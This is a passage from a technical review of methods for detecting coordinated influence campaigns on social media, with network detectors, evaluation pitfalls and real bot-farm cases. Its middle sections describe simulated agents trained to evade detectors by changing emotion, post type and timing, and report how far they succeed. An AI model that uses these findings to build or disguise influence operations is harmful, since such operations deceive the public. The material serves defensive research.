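A network built from a whole month of data is broadly accurate. Nine of its ten American communities and five of its seven British ones shared more than 60% of their members with a community that Tardelli and colleagues found by tracking the weeks. But the monthly network merged three Labour communities whose activity rose and fell at different times. Membership in a given week also often differed from monthly membership. Only three communities had a J above 0.6 when compared with their monthly versions, and most had a J below 0.4. A monthly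 network can also join accounts that were never active together, the error that Weber and Falzon described.

Tracking a network over successive time windows can detect a campaign better or worse than building one network from the whole period. Tardelli and colleagues tested their method on one month of 2019 data from a labelled operation run by the government of Honduras. Its adapted F1 ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, depending on the length of the windows and the gap between their starting points, compared with 0.82 for a single monthly network. They needed the labels to find the best setting, a three-day window that moved forward two days at a time. An investigator without labels could easily choose a setting that does worse than the single network.

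Using a layer for each type of action can also help detect coordinated accounts that are active at different times. Iannucci and colleagues tested their time-decay method on six simulated coordinated accounts among 40 ordinary ones. In one simulation, the six took turns being active. Using only one type of action, the method split them into two groups and scored an F1 of 0.67, equivalent to finding three of the six with no false alarms. Adding a second type of action, in which all six were active together, raised the score to 1.00.

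Combining layers helps against an operator who rotates accounts in one activity but not in another. The simulation did not include accounts that take turns in every activity. On real campaigns, the best group found from several layers usually had high precision but low recall, and Iannucci and colleagues suspect that combining layers can break up a group that is visible in one of them. Their method also doesn't track how membership changes over time. To track this, an analyst would need a separate layer for each combination of week and action type, with less data in each.

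### From one operator to another

A detector can fail on a new operator even if nobody is trying to evade it. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained detectors on one state's campaigns in Twitter's takedown data and tested them on another's. The detectors used the text of posts, the way posts spread, or both. Most of what they learned was specific to one operator. Their average F1 was 0.84 to 0.92 on the operator they were trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one. Half of the test accounts belonged to campaigns, so the lower scores were barely better than guessing.

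Tian and Rizoiu tried to solve this by training a detector against simulated agents that adapt. They used 20 campaigns from 2018 to 2021, 12 for training and eight for testing. The procedure had five steps:

1. A model learned to imitate the archived accounts. For each post it chose an emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. A separate text generator then wrote the post.
2. Two further versions of this agent had extra practice, one at attracting reactions and the other at getting past a fixed detector.
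3. Each of the three agents then played against a new detector with each of three goals: to avoid detection, to attract engagement, or both. Agent and detector took turns to learn. In a tenth game the imitating agent stayed fixed.
4. Every trained agent faced every trained detector, and the average rate at which the detectors missed an agent became its difficulty.
5. A final detector trained against all ten agents. It started with the easiest and practised most on those it was missing most often.

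The detector reads an account's history one post at a time, and after each post it flags the account, clears it or keeps reading. Training penalized it twice as heavily for missing a campaign account as for raising a false alarm.

The final detector missed 15% of the adaptive agents, compared with 43% for a detector trained only on the 12 archived campaigns. Its false alarm rate was also slightly lower, at 10% compared with 12%. But the final detector had trained against these same agents, so this result mostly reflects memorization, and the unseen operators are a better test. The table gives F1 averaged over campaign and ordinary accounts, with a range for the three sets of adaptive agents.

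| Detector | What it uses | Operators seen in training | Unseen operator | Unseen operator, later period | Adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Fused coordination network | Co-action links | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.73 |
| IOHunter | Links and text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Trained on archives only | Account histories | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.28–0.65 |
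| Trained against agents too | Account histories | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78–0.87 |

Training against agents raised the score on unseen operators from 0.62 to 0.81. The score reached only 0.74 when the agents came in random order and 0.67 when the hardest came first.

The two methods that use links did well without any such training. The difference between IOHunter's 0.79 and 0.81 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Links between accounts therefore seem to carry over to new operators better than the habits of single accounts do. Nobody in this comparison trained a link-based detector against adaptive agents. Combining the two approaches might work better than using either alone.

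### When agents seek an audience

Tian and Rizoiu also found that agents trained only to attract engagement tended to become easier to detect. As these agents trained, the score of a detector that was no longer being updated rose from 0.73 to 0.92. One agent learned to retweet about once a minute with strong emotion, while the agent that only imitated the archived campaigns waited about ten minutes between retweets. The archived campaigns had also been caught through fast, emotional retweeting, so the detector had already learned that pattern.

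The effect varied between agents. Tian and Rizoiu estimated each agent's chance of remaining unflagged. Compared with the imitating agent, this chance was 11 and 5 percentage points lower for two of the engagement-seeking agents, but 2 points higher for the one that had practised attracting reactions beforehand. That agent also gained by far the most predicted engagement.

When agents that were already trying to avoid detection were also given the goal of engagement, they lost 3 to 12 points of the protection they had gained. This suggests that an operator who wants an audience has to accept a higher risk of detection, but the experiments used reactions predicted by a model, not reactions from real people.

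### Attacking the finished detector

A detector may do well only because its opponents have stopped adapting. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors and trained new agents for 100 rounds to evade each one. The detector trained only on archives had missed 28% to 46% of the original agents, and by the end it missed 52% to 81% of the new ones. The miss rate of the detector trained against all ten agents rose less, from 12–16% to 18–23%.

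A detector trained against only one type of agent missed 31% of new agents of that type but 64% of new imitating agents. Training against varied opponents therefore seems to protect better than training against a single difficult one.

The new agents had a limited number of rounds and could change only the same three things as before. An operator who had more time or could change other things might do better. But a real operator may wait weeks to learn which accounts a platform has removed, so 100 rounds of feedback could take a long time to collect.

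### Agents that cannot choose their links

These experiments don't test link-based detection against an operator who adapts. Tian and Rizoiu's own detector uses the history of one account at a time, and the agents choose emotion, post type and timing, but not whom to follow, whose posts to repost or which other agents to act with. The scores of the two link-based methods against these agents are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would perform against agents that could rearrange their links.

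None of the studies described so far lets agents choose their links while a link-based detector learns to detect them. The agents that Orlando and colleagues simulated did choose whom to follow and repost, but the simulation did not test them against a detector. A useful experiment would add such a detector and measure how much reach agents lose when they avoid sharing the same posts. Until someone runs that experiment, any estimate of how well coordination networks detect such agents is mostly guesswork.

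### Changes in real operations

Two Six Technologies, the contractor whose count of Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X appears in the first section, reports that these accounts now behave more like people. Between 2024 and 2026, they halved their output and posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones were inactive for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. The median pro-Russian account now uses six languages, up from two. The accounts also change purpose. One created in 2024 that presented itself as American later shared a video attacking Armenia's prime minister during an election there.

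Two Six Technologies thinks avoiding bot detection is one reason for the changes, but accounts' behaviour alone can't confirm a motive. Its models found the accounts with average precision of 86% and recall of 83%, and the accounts they missed may have changed differently. The study also leaves out disposable accounts that push a single story and accounts that never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. It doesn't attribute the accounts to either government.

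When accounts post less, their co-action links weaken by an amount that depends on which posts they drop. If every account drops the same half of a campaign's posts, two accounts will share half as many as before. If each account drops half at random, two accounts will share only a quarter as many, because each has a one-in-two chance of keeping a given post. A fixed cut-off for link strength chosen in 2024 could therefore miss many of the same accounts in 2026.

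Shared reposts may still be useful, because only 10% of the inauthentic accounts' posts in 2026 had original content. Much of that content came from a small group of pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers each, and the rest of the network reposted it.

### Change itself as a clue

If campaign accounts change their behavior in unusual ways, a detector can look for those changes. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) write each account's history as two strings of symbols, one for its actions and one for the content of its posts. In the action string, T stands for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. They split the strings into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, then measure how much each session differs from the one before.

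One measure is the cosine distance between symbol counts. In a simplified version that counts only single symbols, a session of two posts and one repost followed by a session of three reposts has a distance of 0.55, while two identical sessions have a distance of 0. The distances for an account's actions and content go into two histograms with ten bars each. These 20 numbers describe how the account changes, and a classifier gives the account the same label as the known accounts with the most similar numbers.

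Ordinary users usually changed moderately from one session to the next. Some bots hardly changed, and others changed drastically. Accounts in the same influence campaign tended to change in similar ways, but the pattern differed between campaigns.

On 32 campaigns from Twitter's takedown data, linking accounts by behaviour change had an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for synchronised activity, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for shared reposts. It scored highest on 24 of the 32. Shared reposts were much less consistent, scoring zero on nine campaigns and at least 0.95 on four. On the fox8 botnet, behaviour change scored 0.94, but shared reposts and synchronised activity both scored 0.99.

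The comparison probably gives the new method an advantage, because its classifier learned from labelled accounts in the campaign it was tested on, whereas the link methods normally use no labels. Because each campaign changes in its own way, the result doesn't show that a classifier trained on one operator's accounts would detect another's.

The classifier may also have done well partly by learning to separate busy accounts from quiet ones. Most of the ordinary accounts in the takedown comparison posted only sporadically, and an account with just two measured distances can fill at most two bars of each histogram, however it behaves. Behaviour change is therefore best used to extend a partly exposed network, where labels from the same campaign exist and an analyst can compare accounts with similar amounts of activity.

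### A detector built for changing links

*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect LLM-driven bots that change both their writing and their connections. It divides an account's history into periods and builds a separate network for each. One part of the system analyses the account's profile and posts, and the other combines the account's features with those of its neighbours in each period. A training rule discourages the two parts from learning the same thing. The system averages its results over the periods and labels the account as a human, a traditional bot or an LLM-driven bot.

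BotDMM's accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 85.6% for the best of 12 other detectors. Its accuracy fell to 87.3% without the part that uses links. On a second dataset, which included simulated Reddit bots, BotDMM's accuracy was 95.4%.

The changes over time in the main test were largely artificial. Duan and colleagues took labelled Twitter accounts and replaced the posts and profiles of 3,000 bots with LLM-written text from Chirper.ai, a social network for AI characters. They assumed that each account's posts and neighbours were listed in chronological order, divided the lists into equal parts, and used an existing procedure to rewire the links in each part.

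Duan and colleagues never tested their system with only the time dimension removed, so its contribution is unknown. Averaging over the periods also discards most of the information about the order in which links changed. They acknowledge that the system doesn't capture how LLM-driven bots decide whom to connect with. The results support combining text with links, but they don't yet show that following links through time improves detection.

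### Keeping the network and its labels current

None of these studies compares schedules for rebuilding a network or rules for retiring old seeds, so any advice has to be inferred from their results. During an election or another fast-moving event, a one-week window that moves forward daily is a reasonable start, because Tardelli and colleagues saw large changes within days. A quiet campaign may produce too few links in a week and need a longer window.

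The overlap J can show whether rebuilding is frequent enough. If a community stays the same size and keeps a share k of its members, then J = k / (2 − k). Replacing 20% of the members each week gives a J of 0.67 after one week and 0.26 after four, if those who leave don't return. A sensible rule would be to rebuild often enough to keep J between consecutive networks above 0.5, which means that less than a third of the members have changed. Also comparing each network with the first one shows whether members are being replaced or the same accounts keep leaving and returning.

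Several measures are worth watching together, since each can miss changes that another reveals.

| Measure | What a large change may mean |
|---|---|
| Size of a group | A new topic, a recruitment drive or a platform takedown |
| Overlap with earlier members | Replacement of accounts, even if the group's size is steady |
| Arrivals and departures | Rotation of the same accounts, if overall membership is stable |
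| Posting speed, post types and languages | A change of tactics, or a new owner |
| Share of newly confirmed campaign accounts that the detector missed | A detector that needs retraining |

The posting-habits row doesn't require labels. Tian and Rizoiu combined emotion, post type and timing into a single distance between two groups of accounts. Across 18 pairs of groups, a detector trained on one group generally did worse on the other when the distance was larger (rank correlation −0.58). A large distance is therefore a good reason to test a detector soon, but a detector can also fail when the distance is small. Accounts run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, were the closest group to those of the Internet Research Agency, yet the detector trained only on archives missed 58% of the GRU accounts. Training against agents reduced this to 27%.

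Detectors need retraining as well as fresh networks. When Tian and Rizoiu tested on campaigns from 2021, leaving 2020 out of the training data lowered the F1 of the archive-only detector from 0.74 to 0.55, and that of the detector trained against agents from 0.86 to 0.79. Leaving out a year also reduces the amount of training data, so the data's age may not explain the whole drop, but a gap of a year is clearly risky. Newly confirmed campaigns are most useful if the investigator tests the old detector on them before adding them to the training data.

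Old seeds need different treatment depending on why they are out of date. An account that a platform has removed can't form new links, so it drops out of the current network. If an account has been sold or repurposed, its old label may be wrong, and analysts should recheck the label before using it. An inactive account should stay on file, because operators reuse old accounts.

The layered network of Tardelli and colleagues could let the influence of seeds fade gradually. Suppose a removed campaign account was linked to account B last week, and B is linked to account C this week. This week's network alone contains no route from the seed to C. Merging the two weeks gives C a contribution of 0.02, the same as any account two links from a campaign seed in the earlier worked example. In a layered network, the route also passes through the tie between B's copies in the two layers. A tie strength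 of 0.5 reduces the contribution to 0.01, and each further week halves it again.

Seeds for ordinary accounts should lose weight at the same rate as campaign seeds. If only the campaign seeds lose weight, the ordinary ones gain relative influence, and accounts near the boundary start to look ordinary just because time has passed.

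## Measuring a detector's accuracy before using it

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from datasets in which campaign accounts are far more common than on real platforms. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, for example, half the accounts belonged to campaigns. A detector that does well on such data can still produce mostly false alarms on a real platform.

### When campaign accounts are rare

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 800 accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 ordinary accounts, or 9,990. Only 800 of its 10,790 flags are right, so its precision is 7.4%.

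In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the prevalence (the campaign's share of all accounts), R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. The table keeps the recall at 80% and the prevalence at 0.1%.

| False-positive rate | Ordinary accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44% |
| 0.08% | 799 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 89% |

ROC-AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare campaign accounts are. A score of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of ordinary accounts rank above a campaign account, which here is 9,990 accounts. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has a ROC-AUC of about 0.99. Raising its threshold until half the flagged accounts were campaign accounts would cut its recall from 80% to about 44%.

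Precision and average precision are realistic only if the test data have about the same share of campaign accounts as the platform. That share varies widely across current datasets. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used data on 26 Twitter campaigns. After filtering, one Russian dataset had 20 campaign accounts and 25,550 ordinary ones, while the Egypt–UAE dataset had 224 and 242. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on both datasets would have a precision of about 6% on the Russian data and 99% on the Egypt–UAE data.

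### Judging groups instead of accounts

Suppose clustering divides the same million accounts into 2,000 groups, and ten of them belong to the campaign, with 100 accounts each. The prevalence among groups is 0.5%, five times the prevalence among accounts. A detector that judges whole groups with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags eight campaign groups and about 20 ordinary ones, so its precision is 29%. An analyst can review 28 groups by hand, which would be impossible with 10,790 separate accounts.

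But the ordinary groups have about 500 members each, so the 20 wrong flags cover about 10,000 people, as many as before. Judging groups reduces the reviewing work, but it doesn't reduce the harm if the platform acts against every member of a flagged group.

A test also needs a rule for scoring groups that mix campaign accounts with innocent ones. If a group counts as a correct find when more than half its members belong to the campaign, almost half the accounts in it may be innocent. The test should therefore report precision for groups and for individual accounts.

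Evidence from many members could make errors about groups much rarer than errors about single accounts if the errors about members were independent. But members of a fan club, for example, have similar habits, so a detector that is wrong about one of them will probably be wrong about many.

The same dependence makes a test less informative than one with the same number of independent accounts. Suppose the test data contain ten campaigns of 100 accounts each, and the results for accounts in the same campaign have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), the 1,000 accounts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. *Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning* (Jensen and Neville, 2002) also warns that such dependence can strongly bias a learning algorithm towards certain features, whether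 or not they are predictive.

### What takedown data contain and omit

Takedown data are still the main source of labels, including for recent detectors such as ALETHEIA. These data cover only the accounts a platform found, and *TeleTwin* describes such labels as incomplete and biased towards what platforms already detect.

Missing labels can make a detector's precision look too low and its recall look too high. Suppose a campaign has 200 accounts and the platform removed 100 of them. A detector flags 60 of the removed accounts, 20 that the platform missed and 20 ordinary ones. Measured against the takedown list, its precision and recall are both 60%. Its real precision is 80%, because the 20 accounts the platform missed were flagged correctly, and its real recall is 40%, because it found 80 of the 200 accounts. If the platform found its 100 accounts through shared reposts, the comparison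 will also unfairly favor a detector that uses shared reposts over one that uses other links.

Because the archives label accounts rather than individual posts, a hijacked account's record includes everything its owner posted before the campaign took it over, as Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) note in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. Twitter's definition of an information operation also required a link to a state, so purely commercial campaigns are largely missing. Their data end in 2020, before operators had ChatGPT, and X no longer offers the original archives.

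### Choosing the ordinary accounts

Testing also requires ordinary accounts for comparison, often called controls. Random users are a poor choice because many of them never discuss politics, so a detector could do well just by recognising political accounts. Seckin and colleagues instead looked for people who took part in the same conversations as the campaigns. For each of 26 campaigns, they searched for other accounts that had used the same hashtags as the campaign's accounts on the same day, and collected up to 100 of each account's posts from that day. This produced more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts.

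The controls still match the campaign accounts only loosely. In the median campaign, they covered 31% of the campaign's hashtags and 44% of its active days. A campaign account that never used hashtags may have no proper counterpart. Popular hashtags also bring in very active accounts, some of which may belong to other coordinated networks. If a campaign account used #crypto, the controls might include a ring of cryptocurrency spammers, and detecting that ring would count as an error.

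Campaign and control accounts differ most in the length of their records, which also affected the test of node pruning. In the Cuban data, campaign accounts average about 9,500 posts each, because the archives contain their whole histories, while controls average about 45. A rule that flagged everyone with more than 100 posts would seem excellent on this data but be useless on a real platform. Seckin and colleagues suggest selecting campaign and control accounts that were active over similar periods.

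Finding campaigns in this data without labels is hard, even with these differences to use. Pote and colleagues linked accounts by hashtags, URLs, reposted posts, reposted users and posting times, and kept only links stronger than chance would explain. They scored each account by the largest number of link types connecting it to any one other account. The median ROC-AUC over the 26 campaigns was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Node pruning reached 0.83 in the earlier test on six campaigns, but that test used tuned cut-offs and different filtering.

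### Benchmarks that a single question can solve

Research on bots shows the risk of careless data collection. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) compared the best published bot detectors with decision trees made of one to four yes-or-no questions. On most datasets, the trees' accuracy was within five percentage points of the best detector's.

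A detector can score well on a dataset because of how its accounts were collected and labelled. In one widely used dataset, asking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated humans from bots with 98% accuracy. The humans came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which researchers had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes. In TwiBot-20, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. The dataset's makers had started from well-known accounts and automatically labelled verified ones as human.

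Hays and colleagues then tested a more flexible classifier on each of ten datasets after training it on the other nine. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on bots and on humans, was between 0.52 and 0.57 on six datasets, where guessing would give 0.50. It was clearly higher, between 0.77 and 0.84, on only three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The classifier used only a few basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so richer features might transfer better.

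These datasets are old and concern bots, but the check is easy to run and works for campaigns too. If a decision tree with a few questions nearly matches a complex detector on one dataset, and neither does well on another, the high scores on the first probably reflect how the data was collected.

### Leakage through links

A random split between training and test sets, like the one used to test ALETHEIA, puts linked accounts on both sides. If a campaign account has ten links to other campaign accounts and 80% of all accounts go into training, the chance that none of its neighbours is in the training set is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Almost every campaign account in the test set therefore has neighbours whose labels were used in training, while accounts in a newly discovered campaign have none.

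*Network Report* (2022), a proposed standard for describing network datasets, warns that this kind of leakage is likely whenever training and testing use a single network. It distinguishes transductive tests, in which the model trains on the whole network except the test labels, from inductive tests, in which new accounts appear only during the test. A transductive test is fair if the task is to find the rest of a partly exposed network, but it is a poor measure of how well a detector would find a new network.

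Biochemists have the same problem with related molecules. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) links similar items and puts each connected component entirely in either the training set or the test set. If one component holds most of the data, *Refnd* divides it with the Leiden algorithm and deletes every training item that still has a link to a test item. On 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, this method gave lower but probably more realistic scores than a random split.

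For influence campaigns, all of an operator's accounts should go in either the training set or the test set. Separating components is not enough, because one operator can run several groups with no links between them. Pote and colleagues found two clusters of Internet Research Agency accounts that spread the same fabricated stories through tools called "masss post4" and "masss post5". The clusters had no accounts in common, so a split by component could put one in training and the other in testing. The same applies to Seckin and colleagues' data, where Twitter's documentation would justify merging some of the 26 campaigns, such as China_1 and China_2.

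Two operators may also share a supplier. Pote and colleagues found 48 apps with names beginning with "erased" that had posted for 12 campaigns, and suspect that a single service rented them out. A detector that learned these names would seem to work on new operators, but it might only be detecting customers of the same service. Detecting them would be useful while the service lasted, but a test should count those detections separately.

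A detector can also be tested on communities it wasn't trained on. *BSG4Bot* (2024) reports training four detectors on one of the ten communities in TwiBot-22 and testing them on the other nine. The best had an average accuracy of 81%. Only 14% of the accounts in TwiBot-22 are bots, so if the communities had the same mix, labelling every account human would be more accurate, at 86%.

### What happened with unseen campaigns and parliaments

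In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) measured how much accuracy a detector can lose on new cases. They studied ten Twitter campaigns and four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of accounts. Their classifier classified the activity of a whole community using 42 statistics, such as the number of accounts that shared a URL within a minute of each other.

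Using a week's activity at a time, the classifier had an F1 of 0.98 when it had trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns and communities, but only 0.71 when the tested campaigns and communities were new. Recall fell from 0.98 to 0.88, so the classifier still found most campaign activity. Precision fell from above 0.98 to 0.60 because it often mistook legitimate activity for campaign activity.

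In the test with new cases, campaigns supplied about a third of the activity. When their share was one in nine, precision fell to 28%. By the formula above, prevalence alone would have lowered it to about 27%. If only one community in 1,000 were a campaign, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.3%.

Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often misjudged legitimate communities. On three of them, politicians were reacting to public events: the 2019 State of the Union address, President Trump's declaration of a national emergency, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The errors on the other seven days had no obvious cause, and there was relatively little coordinated activity on those days, so excluding major events would not remove most of the errors.

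These results are only a rough guide to other groups, because the researchers had just four legitimate communities and reused them to get enough examples. On the day they analysed in detail, the classifier mostly treated a large, well-connected retweet network as a sign of legitimacy. That might be peculiar to politicians and academics, and activists who organise through shared hashtags could look more suspicious.

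### Auditing errors among sincere groups

The test data should include fan groups and news aggregators, as well as the protests, boycotts and emergency announcements by democratic institutions that Mannocci and colleagues list. They should also include groups that act alike by chance. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of several civil-society groups that happen to raise the same issue. Without these cases, the false-positive rate covers only people who act separately.

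A detector can have a low average error rate but a high error rate in one community. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 football fans and 0.03% of the other 989,000 ordinary accounts. It makes about 800 errors, a rate of 0.08%, which is the same rate that gave 50% precision in the first example. About 500 of the 800 people wrongly flagged are football fans. In the Telegram experiment, errors were similarly uneven between political communities.

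An audit should therefore report the false-positive rate for each community and the number of accounts used to measure it. If a detector flags none of eight channels, its true false-positive rate for such channels could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.08% would take about 3,750 accounts with no errors, and more if errors tend to occur together.

Someone other than the detector's designers should define the communities, based on information the detector doesn't use, such as profile descriptions or membership lists. The audit should cover several groups of each kind, since one football club's fans may organise very differently from another's. It should also include both quiet weeks and weeks with an election, a disaster or a cup final, because the errors in Congress and Parliament partly depended on the date.

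### A test protocol

No published standard sets limits for these tests, so the limits below are judgement calls. They assume that a person will review every flag before the platform acts, that at least half the flags must be right, and that the detector must find at least 40% of campaign accounts. The bell-curve detector described earlier would narrowly pass.

1. Set the limits before anyone sees the results, and state whether the detector is meant to extend known networks or find new ones.
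2. Split the data by operator and period. Train on the oldest campaigns, choose thresholds on later ones from other operators, and keep the newest operators for the final test. Choose time windows and link cut-offs without looking at the final test data. If the detector uses a seven-day window, leave a gap so that no window contains days from both sides of a split.
3. Freeze the threshold. Yang and Menczer's text classifier looked good at its best threshold on balanced data, then flagged 41% of randomly chosen accounts.
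4. Run the detector on the whole network, then estimate the false-positive rate from a random sample of its results. Sampling accounts first would destroy the network, since a random 10% of accounts keeps only about 1% of the links.
5. Check the sample's flagged accounts by hand. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 accounts contains about 100 unlabelled campaign accounts. A detector with 80% recall would flag 80 of them, and counting these as errors would double a true false-positive rate of 0.08%.
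6. Calculate precision at the prevalence expected in use, and repeat the calculation at a tenth of that prevalence in case campaigns are rarer than expected.
7. Remove each type of link in turn, and compare the full detector with one that uses no links.
8. Run the stress tests on the held-out campaigns, against a background of real accounts. A simulated background can make every detector fail, as it did on Telegram.

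The sample in step 4 has to be large. With 10,000 ordinary accounts and a false-positive rate of 0.08%, a tester would expect eight errors. Because of chance, eight errors are compatible with true rates from about 0.03% to 0.16%, and so with a precision from 34% to 70%. With 100,000 accounts, the range of precision narrows to about 45–56%.

| Test | What the tester does | Result that should stop deployment |
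|---|---|---|
| New operator and period | Uses only campaigns and communities absent from training | Recall below 40%, or precision below 50% at the expected prevalence |
| Threshold | Applies the frozen threshold to a calm week and an election week | Precision below 50% in either week |
| Simple rival | Trains a four-question tree and a classifier without links | Either one does as well as the full detector |
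| Link types | Removes one type of link at a time | Recall falls by more than half when a single type is missing |
| Sincere groups | Measures errors in each community | More than 1% of any community flagged, or most of any one group |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the campaign's posts and leaves its links and timing alone | Recall below 40% at the frozen threshold |
| Slow tempo | Spreads the posts out, down to one campaign post per account per day | No threshold gives both 40% recall and 50% precision |
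| Low homophily | Reduces direct links between campaign accounts to the level expected by chance, then below it | Campaign accounts rank below ordinary ones (ROC-AUC under 0.50) |
| Account turnover | Replaces a fifth of the campaign's accounts each week with new ones | Recall below 40% among the replacements after four weeks |

The link test matters even if no operator adapts, because a platform can withdraw the data. In the study by Pote and colleagues, adding the app each account posted from raised the median ROC-AUC from 0.56 to 0.64, but Twitter has since removed this information. App links can also be misleading. Turkish and Russian accounts ended up in one group only because both used Hootsuite, a commercial tool for scheduling posts.

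Evaluators should run the stress tests together as well as separately, because a campaign can be slow, use reworded messages and have few internal links at the same time. A detector that fails one test may still suit a narrower job. For example, one that fails only the paraphrase test could be used to search for copied messages, as long as nobody treats an empty result as evidence that there is no campaign.

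## Confirming a suspected network and acting on it

A detector that passes these tests still only finds groups of accounts that act together more than chance explains. Before anyone removes a group or accuses someone of running it, four findings each need separate evidence: that the accounts are coordinated, that they are inauthentic, that a language model drives them, and that a named actor runs them.

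| Finding | What links can show | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Repeated co-actions that popularity, activity and shared interests don't explain | A check for innocent causes, such as a news event or a fan club |
| Inauthenticity | Hints, such as batches of similar accounts | Registration emails, phone numbers, device and login records, or proof that a profile is false |
| Use of a language model | Very little | Leaked prompts, the operator's software, or a model provider's logs |
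| A named actor | Ties to accounts that someone has already attributed | Payments, domain records, seized servers, internal documents, witnesses |

Shared registration details and devices also link accounts, but usually only the platform has those records. Two accounts that use the same phone are harder to explain innocently than two that share reposts. Some cases are still innocent, because families share devices and an agency may run several clients' accounts from one office.

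### The 968 accounts of a Russian bot farm

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced a search of 968 X accounts and the seizure of two domains. It said an editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the development of software for running fake accounts, and that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had access to it.

The case began with a tip, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*. An unnamed US agency told the FBI about the project, and the FBI then looked for corroboration:

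1. X supplied the email addresses behind the suspect accounts, many of which used unfamiliar domains.
2. The company that sold the domains had registered them to a fake person who used a Lithuanian VPN, a service that hides a user's location.
3. A Google account associated with the domains came from a Russian internet address.
4. That account's recovery address led to a second address, and the second led to a third.
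5. The third address listed the phone number of an RT employee who had worked on the bot farm.

Shared email domains helped connect the accounts, but the public documents don't mention clustering them by behaviour. X had already suspended many of the accounts, and the Justice Department didn't say how X found them.

Links based on behaviour might have worked only partly. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Canadian and Dutch agencies, describes the software. Most of the accounts that the bots followed had more than 100,000 followers, so an investigator would have learned little from those follows. But the bots repeated each other's false stories, which could create co-action links. The software also gave every bot the same user agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website,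 and X could see this similarity.

According to the advisory's records, both domains were at the same internet address in the second half of 2023, and both appeared at the same new address within three days of each other in January 2024. Such evidence needs care because unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an address. The agencies recommend vetting the listed addresses before blocking them.

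The evidence that a language model drove these accounts is weak. The advisory describes AI-generated profile photos and a tool called Faker that filled in biographical details. It also says the software could adapt messages to each persona, but it doesn't identify a language model that wrote them.

The evidence for who ran the accounts varies in strength. CyberScoop reports that investigators traced the email addresses and phone numbers used to buy the domains to the software's lead developer. The evidence for the FSB's role comes largely from the unnamed agency's tip, which outsiders can't check.

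Two months later, the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) attributed another campaign, Doppelganger, to Russian companies directed by the Russian Presidential Administration. In it, an FBI agent cited one company's project proposals and its notes from strategy meetings with Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in that administration. Investigators could have used network data to connect Doppelganger's fake profiles to its 32 domains, but not to those meetings.

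### X's 200,000 accounts

In August 2026 X said that its safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. According to the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy. X did not explain its method, so outsiders don't know whether it used link analysis. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X also gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing.

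Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, checked a small part of X's claim. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

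Accounts this short-lived leave few co-action links. Silva and colleagues required at least ten posts per account, so their method would have discarded all these accounts. X may have used registration or device records instead, but it hasn't said so.

Linvill also noticed that some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which describes operators who used ChatGPT to polish their work reports and write code for logging in to several platforms automatically. OpenAI linked the operators to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. This is good evidence about the accounts that posted the matching material, but it doesn't cover the other 199,800.

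### Operators who reported to their superiors through ChatGPT

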